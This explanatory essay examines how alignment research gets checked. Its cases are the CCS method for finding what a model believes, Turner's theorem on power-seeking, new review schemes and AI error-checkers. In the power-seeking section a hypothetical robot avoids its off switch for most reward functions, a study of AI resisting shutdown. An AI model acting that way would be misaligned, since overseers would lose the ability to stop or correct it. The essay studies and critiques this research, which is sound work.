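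*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) contains this proof and was published a year after the CCS preprint. It also contains a proof that an existing probe can be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers, without changing its loss. The second proof uses a slightly altered loss function, which corrects a bias in the original.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe can use only features that the model represents in a simple way, and it probably can't count words. CCS could still work well if truth were usually the easiest suitable feature to find. An early commenter on Burns's companion post on the Alignment Forum had already identified this as the main question, arguing that how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether a method uses labels.

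### What forum critics found

Burns wrote that companion post in December 2022, the same month as the preprint, and described the method more cautiously than the paper did. He acknowledged that CCS might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes. But he expected a model to have only a few "truth-like" features, so researchers could list them and work out which one they wanted.

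Robert Huben disagreed in a critique post later that month. Language models are good at playing roles, so Huben thought a model might represent hundreds of political and cultural viewpoints, each with its own consistent set of answers. A commenter under Burns's post gave a more mathematical version of this objection. If a model stores each of *d* facts in a separate dimension, with +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation, then any probe direction made up of +1s and −1s is consistent, which gives 2ᵈ truth-like features. The commenter thought real models were unlikely to store facts exactly this way, but might well store groups of facts, such as those that one political party believes.

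In March 2023, Fabien Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reports new experiments with the paper's code. Roger used a modified version of the code, warning that the two original copies contained "major bugs". CCS passed one important test, since a single probe could classify statements from many datasets with little loss of accuracy. But Roger also found several problems.

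The loss doesn't indicate which of a probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues had scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. Roger found that untrained probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate by a factor of five, but he agreed that researchers should use untrained probes as a baseline.

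Roger also trained a series of 20 probes, each in a direction at right angles to all previous ones. Their accuracy fell only slightly over the series. On UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there were many truth-like directions and that it might be hard to tell which of them matched the model's beliefs. Burns thought the probes might all be separating the same two groups of statements in slightly different ways. Roger's experiment couldn't rule this out, because similar accuracy doesn't show whether two probes would disagree on the questions that matter most.

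The most damaging result was that, on new questions, the CCS probes often rated the "Yes" and "No" versions as both true or both false, yet usually still picked the right answer. Their loss was sometimes higher than that of a probe that ignores the question and always answers 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2 (0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)²). If a probe is accurate on questions where it isn't consistent, consistency is a poor explanation of its accuracy.

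Readers could easily have missed this because a histogram in the paper's main figure showed results for the training questions without saying so. Roger asked Burns about the figure before posting. Burns acknowledged the omission and said the final ICLR version already specified which questions the histogram covered. He also thought the distinction mattered less for a method without labels, since researchers could always add new questions to the training.

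Several commenters then argued about the linear algebra behind Roger's finding that removing a single direction from the activations lowered every probe's accuracy to chance. One explained mathematically why this would happen with many kinds of data, and another produced the same effect with made-up data points. The commenters engaged well with the technical details here, which Rohin Shah had doubted forum commenters would do.

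#### Evidence in the paper itself

In May 2023, Scott Emmons pointed out that the paper itself contained evidence against the consistency explanation. Burns and colleagues had also tested a simpler method that doesn't use the consistency loss. It subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, which was 2.9 points higher than that of the models' own answers, compared with a 4-point gain for CCS. Emmons concluded that most of the performance came from the pairs of statements.

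Burns and colleagues had interpreted the same figures as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and relatively easy to find. That reading is also reasonable, but it undermines the claim that consistency is what distinguishes truth from other features.

| Date | Critic | Main objection | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Burns, in his own forum post | CCS may find what people would say | Conceptual |
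| December 2022 | Huben | There may be hundreds of truth-like features | Conceptual |
| March 2023 | Roger | Untrained probes do well, and trained ones are often inconsistent on new questions | Methodological |
| May 2023 | Emmons | The pairs explain most of the accuracy | Conceptual |
| July 2023 | Levinstein and Herrmann | Consistency can't guarantee that a feature is truth | Conceptual |
| December 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues | Arbitrary features minimise the loss | Conceptual |

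Levinstein and Herrmann published their objection as an academic preprint. Farquhar and colleagues did the same, and also discussed theirs on the Alignment Forum. The other four objections appeared on the forums first.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS finds in practice. Two of them, Seb Farquhar and Rohin Shah, had taken part in the debates about how to review alignment research. They worked at Google DeepMind and had originally been keen to use CCS.

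Their first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to classify each review as positive or negative. The team added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others, then trained 50 probes from different random starting points. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

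Both versions of a question contain the same added word, so the word alone can't make p⁺ differ from p⁻. But a probe can produce this result by using the word and the answer together. It can give a high probability to "positive" after "Banana" and to "negative" after "Shed". The proof uses this kind of probe, with h standing for the added word.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and did badly on the review itself. The prompt said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers, so a model could reasonably have predicted that the text would continue with her opinion. But plots of the activations showed that the model still represented what the review said, and CCS was supposed to find that information whatever the surrounding text implied. Farquhar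 and colleagues noted that the probes might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end, rather than tracking her beliefs.

A third experiment gave Alice a general bias instead of an opinion on each example. She disliked capitalism, and she answered questions about the topic of a text correctly unless the text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods, including the one Emmons had highlighted, were mostly unaffected by this bias.

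The team also varied the prompt's wording in ordinary ways, without adding distractions. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally. That instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects what the model knows. Finally, CCS and the simpler method agreed more often than two unrelated methods with those accuracies would, which supports Emmons's conclusion.

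In the accompanying forum post, the team put the chance that CCS would be directly useful for alignment below 5%. They were less sure about other consistency-based methods, which they gave about a 30% chance.

### What ICLR's reviewers let through

The ICLR reviewers had everything they needed to make the central objection, because the submission's argument depended on a short formula and substituting another feature into it takes two lines. ICLR's guidelines that year told reviewers to ask whether a paper supports its claims, including whether the results are correct and rigorous.

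The conference accepted the paper by Burns and colleagues as a poster. In the final text, they thank the anonymous reviewers for useful feedback, so the reviews may have improved the paper in other ways. But the paper still says that few features other than truth are likely to have truth's consistency properties. Either no reviewer objected to this claim, or an objection didn't persuade the authors to drop it.

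ICLR reviews papers in the autumn, so its reviewers had probably written their reports before the preprint and forum posts appeared in December, and they are unlikely to have borrowed objections from the forums. Within weeks, forum readers questioned a conceptual claim that survived conference review. This is good support for the argument that forum readers understand the purpose of an alignment result better than conference reviewers do.

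*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* has been only partly corrected. In an earlier version, a histogram's caption described the method as "only leveraging the consistency of truth", a phrase that would have been hard to defend after Emmons's post. The revised caption omits the phrase and specifies that the histogram shows the training questions, but the broader claim in the main text is unchanged.

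#### Enthusiasm on the forums

Forum readers were slow in other respects. Emmons's comparison was available for five months before his post, and the general proof took a year, although thousands of people could have tried substituting another feature into the loss. Many readers were enthusiastic about the results. In January 2024, the reviewer who spent eight hours on the post and paper wrote in the LessWrong Review that the results were somewhat overstated. Someone replied that many people had greatly overrated them and misunderstood why the method worked.

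The loss function itself may have contributed to this. A year later, someone reviewing Emmons's post admitted that the formula had held a certain mystique for them and had given them most of their hope. Specialists who badly wanted a way to detect dishonest AI may have been less inclined to doubt one. Conference reviewers from other areas of machine learning had less reason to be hopeful, but they didn't catch the error either.

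The forum reviewer still saw value in the paper, because it had introduced many academics to the idea of finding a model's knowledge without labels and had shown that simple experiments could make some progress. ICLR could therefore have been right to accept it even if one of its reviewers had spotted the problem.

#### Later tests

The critics changed how other researchers test these methods. Farquhar and colleagues adopted Roger's untrained probe as a baseline. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did the same in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which Roger worked on.

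Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and several newer methods on Llama 3.1 models. On political claims, most methods detected the claim's political leaning rather than its truth. Combining several probes avoided this problem there, but a similar attempt failed on online comments, where the methods detected toxicity. Some methods also assigned as much confidence to answers about political values as to answers about school mathematics, and one of them marked every liberal answer as correct.

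None of the methods worked reliably. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the right answers. Huben and Burns were arguing about the same problem in 2022, but the evidence now comes from more natural examples than bananas and sheds.

### A theorem about power

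In the power-seeking case, forum discussion came before conference review. Alex Turner's original post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, builds on Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. For example, an agent usually can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so whatever its goal is, it has a reason to prevent that.

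Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes (the MDPs in the post's title). An MDP has a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

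The main result is that in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy also tends to lead the agent toward larger sets of possible final states. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

In a small invented example, a robot can press its own off switch or walk into a corridor that leads to three rooms. Once it is off or in a room, it stays that way forever. The four final states are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points per step, in some order, and the corridor is worth nothing. Each of the 24 possible orders is a different reward function.

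A patient robot goes wherever it can earn three points. Being off is worth three points in six of the 24 orders, and a room is worth three points in the other 18, so the optimal policy avoids the off switch for 75% of the reward functions. This follows from a symmetry between the outcomes. If being off is worth the most, swapping its reward with that of any room gives an order in which that room is best, so each order in which being off is best has three counterparts in which a room is best. With 99 rooms, the robot would avoid the off switch for 99% of the reward functions.

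The discount rate matters because the robot needs an extra step to reach a room. It goes to a room only if:

γ × (reward in the best room) > reward for being off

With γ = 0.9, the robot still avoids the off switch in 18 of the 24 orders. With γ = 0.5, a room worth three points is only as attractive as an off state worth 1.5, so the robot also switches itself off when being off is worth two points. It therefore avoids the off switch in only 12 of the 24 orders.

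### From optimal policies to trained ones

The example also shows that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't give the probability that a real developer will choose a reward function that leads to power-seeking. The 75% is a share of possible reward functions, but developers don't choose them at random. Someone who wanted the robot to switch itself off could use one of the six that make this optimal.

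Training may also fail to produce the optimal policy. Suppose a robot receives one point for being off and three for reaching a room. If it tries the off switch first and is rewarded, it could learn to keep pressing the switch and never discover the room, even though avoiding the switch would earn more.

A third gap is that the theorem's agent maximises the reward function, while in most real training an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network. The trained system need not pursue the reward or even represent it. It might still seek power, but researchers would have to show that by studying what training produces.

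None of this makes the mathematics wrong. The title and abstract refer to optimal policies, so a careful reader could see that the results are limited to them. The conceptual error is to conclude that trained AI systems will probably seek power. The abstract made that error easier by introducing the theory as a way to clarify a dispute about what intelligent agents would do.

#### Who gave the warning

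Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, a critical reviewer warned in the LessWrong Review for 2019 that it could be misread. The reviewer thought nobody should cite it as formal proof of a core argument about alignment, or use it for outreach even if a major conference published it. The reviewer also said it did not formalise all of Omohundro's idea, because the only convergent instrumental goal it seemed to address was self-preservation, in the sense of avoiding terminal states.

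The reviewer had noticed that the claims changed between drafts. An early version stated as a theorem that far-sighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources, but by the time of the review this had become a conjecture. Somebody had therefore caught a significant overstatement before NeurIPS published the paper, although it isn't clear whether that was a forum reader, a conference reviewer or an author.

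NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021. The published abstract discusses only optimal policies and doesn't mention that training may produce policies that aren't optimal. If the reviewers asked for such a warning, it wasn't added to the abstract, which is the part most people read. They may also have thought the restriction was obvious, since specialists in reinforcement learning know that trained policies are rarely optimal. In that case, they would have understood the theorem correctly without considering how people worried about AI would use it.

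Turner gave the bluntest warning. In May 2023, about three and a half years after the original forum post and more than a year after the conference, he added a note to the top of the post. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward, and he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who didn't already understand why the picture was unrealistic. He had evidently changed his mind about the significance of his work, and no commenter had persuaded him to add such a warning in the first year.

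The post now has a warning before the argument, which counts as a correction even by a strict standard. The NeurIPS abstract has no equivalent note. A correction would be awkward there because Turner still considered the theorem true but rejected its relevance.

#### A more general theorem

In his note, Turner recommends a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which NeurIPS also published. The follow-up replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes.

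In the robot example, suppose that changing one setting can redirect the robot from the off switch to any of the three rooms. The same counting argument then applies to settings instead of reward functions, and most settings lead to a room. The robot doesn't have to choose optimally, since even one that picked among the four final states at random would avoid the off switch 75% of the time. The follow-up covers decision-makers from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience.

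This deals with the objection that trained systems aren't optimal, but the result is still about most settings, and developers choose their settings deliberately. The theorem alone can't establish whether real training is retargetable in the required way, or how often developers' choices would lead to power-seeking, because both depend on the actual systems.

The follow-up's abstract is the closest thing to a correction in the conference record. The earlier theorem had assumed full observability, but the abstract says that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". Someone who finds only the 2021 paper won't see this.

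## Paid review, published critiques and AI checkers

The founders of a new alignment journal want every paper to be published with caveats like Turner's, written by a reviewer. The journal is one attempt to combine the forums' speed and expertise with a conference's obligation to check papers. Other researchers want conferences to publish critiques of earlier papers, or to use AI to look for errors in every submission.

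### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal in 2026. Its editors pay reviewers, who stay anonymous while they discuss a paper privately with its authors. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer also writes a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own. Under the journal's plans, it covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors who can't agree to its wording may withdraw the paper.

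The organisers first tried reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One paper there presented a mathematical model in which general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once an AI system is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, and that it was unclear which parameter values were reasonable. Someone who reads both the paper's abstract and the reviewer's is less likely to mistake a result about an idealised model for a prediction about real systems.

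A rejected paper gets no reviewer abstract, even though the journal requires nearly every submission to be online already as a preprint. A fatal objection could therefore stay private while the flawed paper circulates, as can happen at NeurIPS. Reviewers are allowed to post their comments publicly, which would solve the problem if they did.

Publishing reviewers' names after a paper is accepted gives them a reason not to approve a flawed one. It does less to protect good papers, because a reviewer who gets a paper rejected remains anonymous. The organisers acknowledge that someone could use this anonymity to get good papers rejected.

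The journal finds some of its reviewers as a forum would, by listing the papers under review and letting any researcher volunteer, but an editor decides whether each volunteer is qualified. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, called this potentially the most powerful way to get a forum's benefits while keeping the essentials of peer review. Volunteers will probably prefer fashionable topics, as forum readers do, but an editor has to find reviewers for papers on other topics too.

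MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published. Three were theoretical, including one on when a panel of misaligned AI reviewers can still safely approve another AI's actions. The fourth surveyed the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but have no turnaround times to report yet.

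### What a review would earn

The organisers expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. They proposed this formula as a starting point:

fee = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and the deadline is four weeks. A 20-page paper has a base fee of $500. An ordinary review that arrives a week early earns:

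$500 + $100 = $600

An excellent review that arrives two weeks early, from the reviewer who also writes the abstract, earns:

2 × $500 + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

For this paper, an excellent review earns a $500 bonus, the same as finishing five weeks early, so the formula favours care over speed. For short papers, speed can earn more. A paper with nine pages of main text, the NeurIPS limit, has a base fee of $280. An excellent review adds another $280, but finishing three weeks early adds $300.

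The page count also excludes appendices, and the formula pays nothing extra for reading code. It would have given a reviewer little financial reason to look for the RLHF paper's faults, which showed only in its appendix and code. The organisers say they will adjust the scheme if it has bad effects, and may introduce an "effective page length" for papers with long appendices.

The journal's organisers consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. That is in the same range as the computing cost of some minimal replications, but it pays for several people to read the paper, not to re-run its experiments. The organisers warn that editors might favour their friends and that reviewers might suspect favourable reviews earn more. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students on visas, can't accept payment, so the journal plans to let them direct the money to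 a charity.

#### The ODYSSEY trial

ODYSSEY offered simpler rates, with no bonus for speed or length. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, plus $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. The average paper had 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the cost per paper was:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850

First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to continue the discussion after the conference. This may mean that a journal should pay for the whole exchange instead of the first report. But the conference's deadlines could also explain why the first reports were prompt, and there was no unpaid group for comparison. The organisers had expected reviewers and authors to argue over the reviewer abstracts, but such arguments were rare. When the organisers described these results, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme.

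ODYSSEY was meant to improve on the previous conference in the series. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, that conference's organisers randomly assigned two papers to each person who had submitted one, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers took more than eight months to publish nine papers, whereas ODYSSEY's target was two months or less.

Journals in other fields are also trying payment. The Company of Biologists pays reviewers for its journal *Biology Open* £220 per manuscript and requires a high-quality review within a set time. Neither the description of this scheme nor the ODYSSEY results include a count of errors found, so the evidence for payment is still limited to speed and editors' impressions of quality.

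#### What the journal accepts

The Alignment Journal is starting with foundational work. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and they give theorems and precise conceptual arguments as examples. They will normally reject benchmark papers without review, and also interpretability results that only describe what someone found inside a model. But they welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems, so the emergent misalignment paper might have qualified.

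The journal also welcomes refutations of published results, but does not yet plan to accept replications of experiments. The proof that arbitrary features minimise the CCS loss would fit its scope well. The critique of the RLHF paper would fit less easily, because it relied on reading one experiment's code and repeating its training.

The editors have adopted two rules that would have helped in earlier cases. Authors must state each caveat as prominently as its seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. The reviewer abstract should also warn readers when authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work. The journal encourages authors to share both, but reviewers don't have to run the code.

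### Putting critiques on the conference record

ICLR's blog post track publishes reviewed posts about existing research, including the critique of the RLHF paper in 2026. A critic who uses the track gets a lasting publication at the same conference as the original paper. But the original doesn't change, so its readers have to find the critique themselves. A blog post probably also does less for a researcher's career than a conference paper, which is discouraging when the work takes months. The track's review can also miss errors, since the published critique still overstates how much the missing text explains.

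Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same standing as the rest of the conference. They argue that these conferences generally can't attach a correction to a published paper or make its authors withdraw it. In their view, ICLR's public comments came closest to an official channel for criticism, but few people see them. ICLR's blog post track seems closer to what Schaeffer and colleagues want, since reviewers assess the posts.

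They give several examples of criticism that had little effect. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned alternative. The researcher described the problem only on Twitter because they believed the field wouldn't value a publication about it. In another case, a critique in the online journal *Distill* received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Critiques usually attract fewer citations than the work they discuss, so that figure is weak evidence that readers missed the critique.

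Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that informal critiques are at an unfair disadvantage against published papers. Because a flawed paper has reviewers' approval and a blog critique does not, the paper's authors can dismiss the critique until people lose interest. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that debates on social media depend on the participants' followings and leave no lasting record. The lack of a record is less of a problem on LessWrong, where posts and replies stay online together.

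They chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. For example, several papers concluded that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. The conclusion depended on the assumption that each new model would train only on the previous one's output. Critics, including some of the people behind the proposal, found little or no decline when they mixed in real data. Repeating the original experiments exactly would not have revealed this conceptual error.

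The proposed track would be hard to staff. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that conferences can improve ordinary review, partly because there are too few qualified reviewers, who have only weeks to read. Their track would draw on the same reviewers, who would have to understand both the original paper and the critique. Critics could take as long as they needed to prepare their case, which should make the reviewers' job easier, but the reviewers would still have to decide who was right.

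They suggest giving the criticised authors an important role in the review. These authors know the work best and can correct misunderstandings, as Evans did in the comments on the "unfiltered" post. But they also have an interest in seeing the critique rejected, so someone independent would need to make the decision.

A track that rewards refutations could also leave researchers with nowhere to publish successful replications. A result like the one Roe's team obtained for the paper on adversarial attacks doesn't refute anything, but it is useful to anyone who wants to build on that paper.

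### AI reviewers and planted errors

An AI reviewer can read every paper, including those that forum readers ignore. Litvak tested several AI reviewers on ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors. These ranged from faulty statistics to measures that didn't capture what the researchers meant to measure. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important information, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

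The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because different systems often missed different errors. Running the same model three times added nothing. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

Litvak cites a similar test across eight subjects, in which the best result was 71.6%. These rates are much higher than the roughly 30% of major errors that individual BMJ reviewers found, but the papers and errors were different, and no human reviewers took Litvak's test.

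Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, of which only about seven per paper corresponded to planted errors. The rest could point to real problems in the original papers or be mistakes by the AI. Combining systems produces even more comments to check. The 11 systems that Litvak ranked made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Somebody would have to go through them, and an editor who is short of expert reviewers will also struggle to find people who can do that.

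An earlier test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used papers closer to alignment research, all accepted by ICML in 2025. AI models inserted errors that undermined a central claim, and five models then listed the passages most likely to contain an error. The best, GPT-5, included the right passage in its first three choices 19.2% of the time and in its first ten 39.1%. This limit on the number of choices probably explains part of the gap from Litvak's results, since Litvak's systems could make any number of comments. Litvak also tested newer models, so the 39.1% is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

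### AI reviews compared with human ones

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones, using 124 manuscripts from a service that gives university researchers feedback before they submit to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

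Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web access. GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews without knowing who had written them, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

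An AI judge might prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors' judgements are a further check. The low rate of incorrect claims is encouraging because it is evidence about false alarms, which Litvak left out. But the study compared the quality of reviews. It didn't test reviewers against a known set of errors or measure whether the reviews led to better papers. The human reviewers' instructions also discouraged them from hunting for a single fatal flaw, which is often the most important thing a reviewer of an alignment paper could find.

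Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

#### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major general AI conference. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The Alignment Journal's team summarises the results in a post on AI in peer review.

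In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest difference was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and put too much emphasis on minor issues. Their view of the AI's technical errors seems to conflict with King and Worthington's finding about incorrect claims, but King and Worthington checked a newer model's claims against the manuscripts, whereas the AAAI figures are the opinions of people who chose to answer a survey.

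Of the reviewers surveyed, 46.6% said the AI reviews raised concerns that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said the AI reviews missed things that people would catch. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation. A conference can therefore give every paper a useful second reading that has little effect on the decision. Some respondents worried instead that chairs would give the AI reviews too much weight.

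In 2025, ICLR used an AI system to check more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, rather than the papers themselves. Reviewers privately received feedback on vague comments or complaints already addressed in the paper. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and human evaluators preferred the new version 89% of the time. Clearer reviews are easier for authors to answer, but they can still miss a paper's main error.

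The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers use AI freely. It may also give them a report from a specialised service, but only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that they don't all focus on the same points. Its team is also interested in having a reviewer and an author each try to persuade an AI arbitrator instead of each other. This could suit factual disputes, such as the one between Cohen and Hudson over what a theorem assumed about its human mentor. The evidence for AI arbitration so far comes from a single rejected ICLR paper.

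### Using AI to check alignment papers

Many alignment experiments resemble psychology more than mathematics, because researchers ask a chatbot questions, score its answers and draw conclusions about its character. Litvak's results may therefore apply fairly well to faults like the small number of questions in the emergent misalignment study, but confirming this would require planting such errors in alignment papers.

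The RLHF paper's unmentioned truncation closely resembles the deletions that every system in Litvak's test failed to catch. An AI that read only the paper would have had to notice that something was missing, but one that also had the code could find the truncation directly, as a LessWrong commenter's AI search did.

That search was run after the critics had published the fault, so it doesn't show how often AI would find an unknown bug or how many false alarms it would raise. But it is inexpensive enough for reviewers to try, though only when authors release their code. It could also help a replication team decide where to look before paying for new training runs.

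There is much less evidence about conceptual errors. In written comments, AAAI-26 participants most often complained that the AI reviews were weak at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. That suggests a limited grasp of the wider subject, but judging a paper's importance is different from spotting a wrong conclusion. Some of the errors Litvak planted were at least partly conceptual, such as unsuitable measures and unjustified claims about causes. Refine, a paid reviewing service, was among the weakest systems on causal claims, though among the best on statistics and study design.

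Planted errors may also be a poor substitute for the conceptual errors in alignment papers. When someone plants an error in a sound paper, a checker can often find it because the changed passage conflicts with the rest. The CCS paper's central claim had no such conflict, so to find the problem a reviewer had to think of a different feature and try it in the formula.

Testing whether AI can find conceptual errors in the CCS paper would prove little, because current models have probably trained on the published critiques. Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing papers that first appeared after January 2025. A fair test for alignment research would need similarly recent papers, and specialists would have to identify the conceptual errors before anyone discussed them in public.
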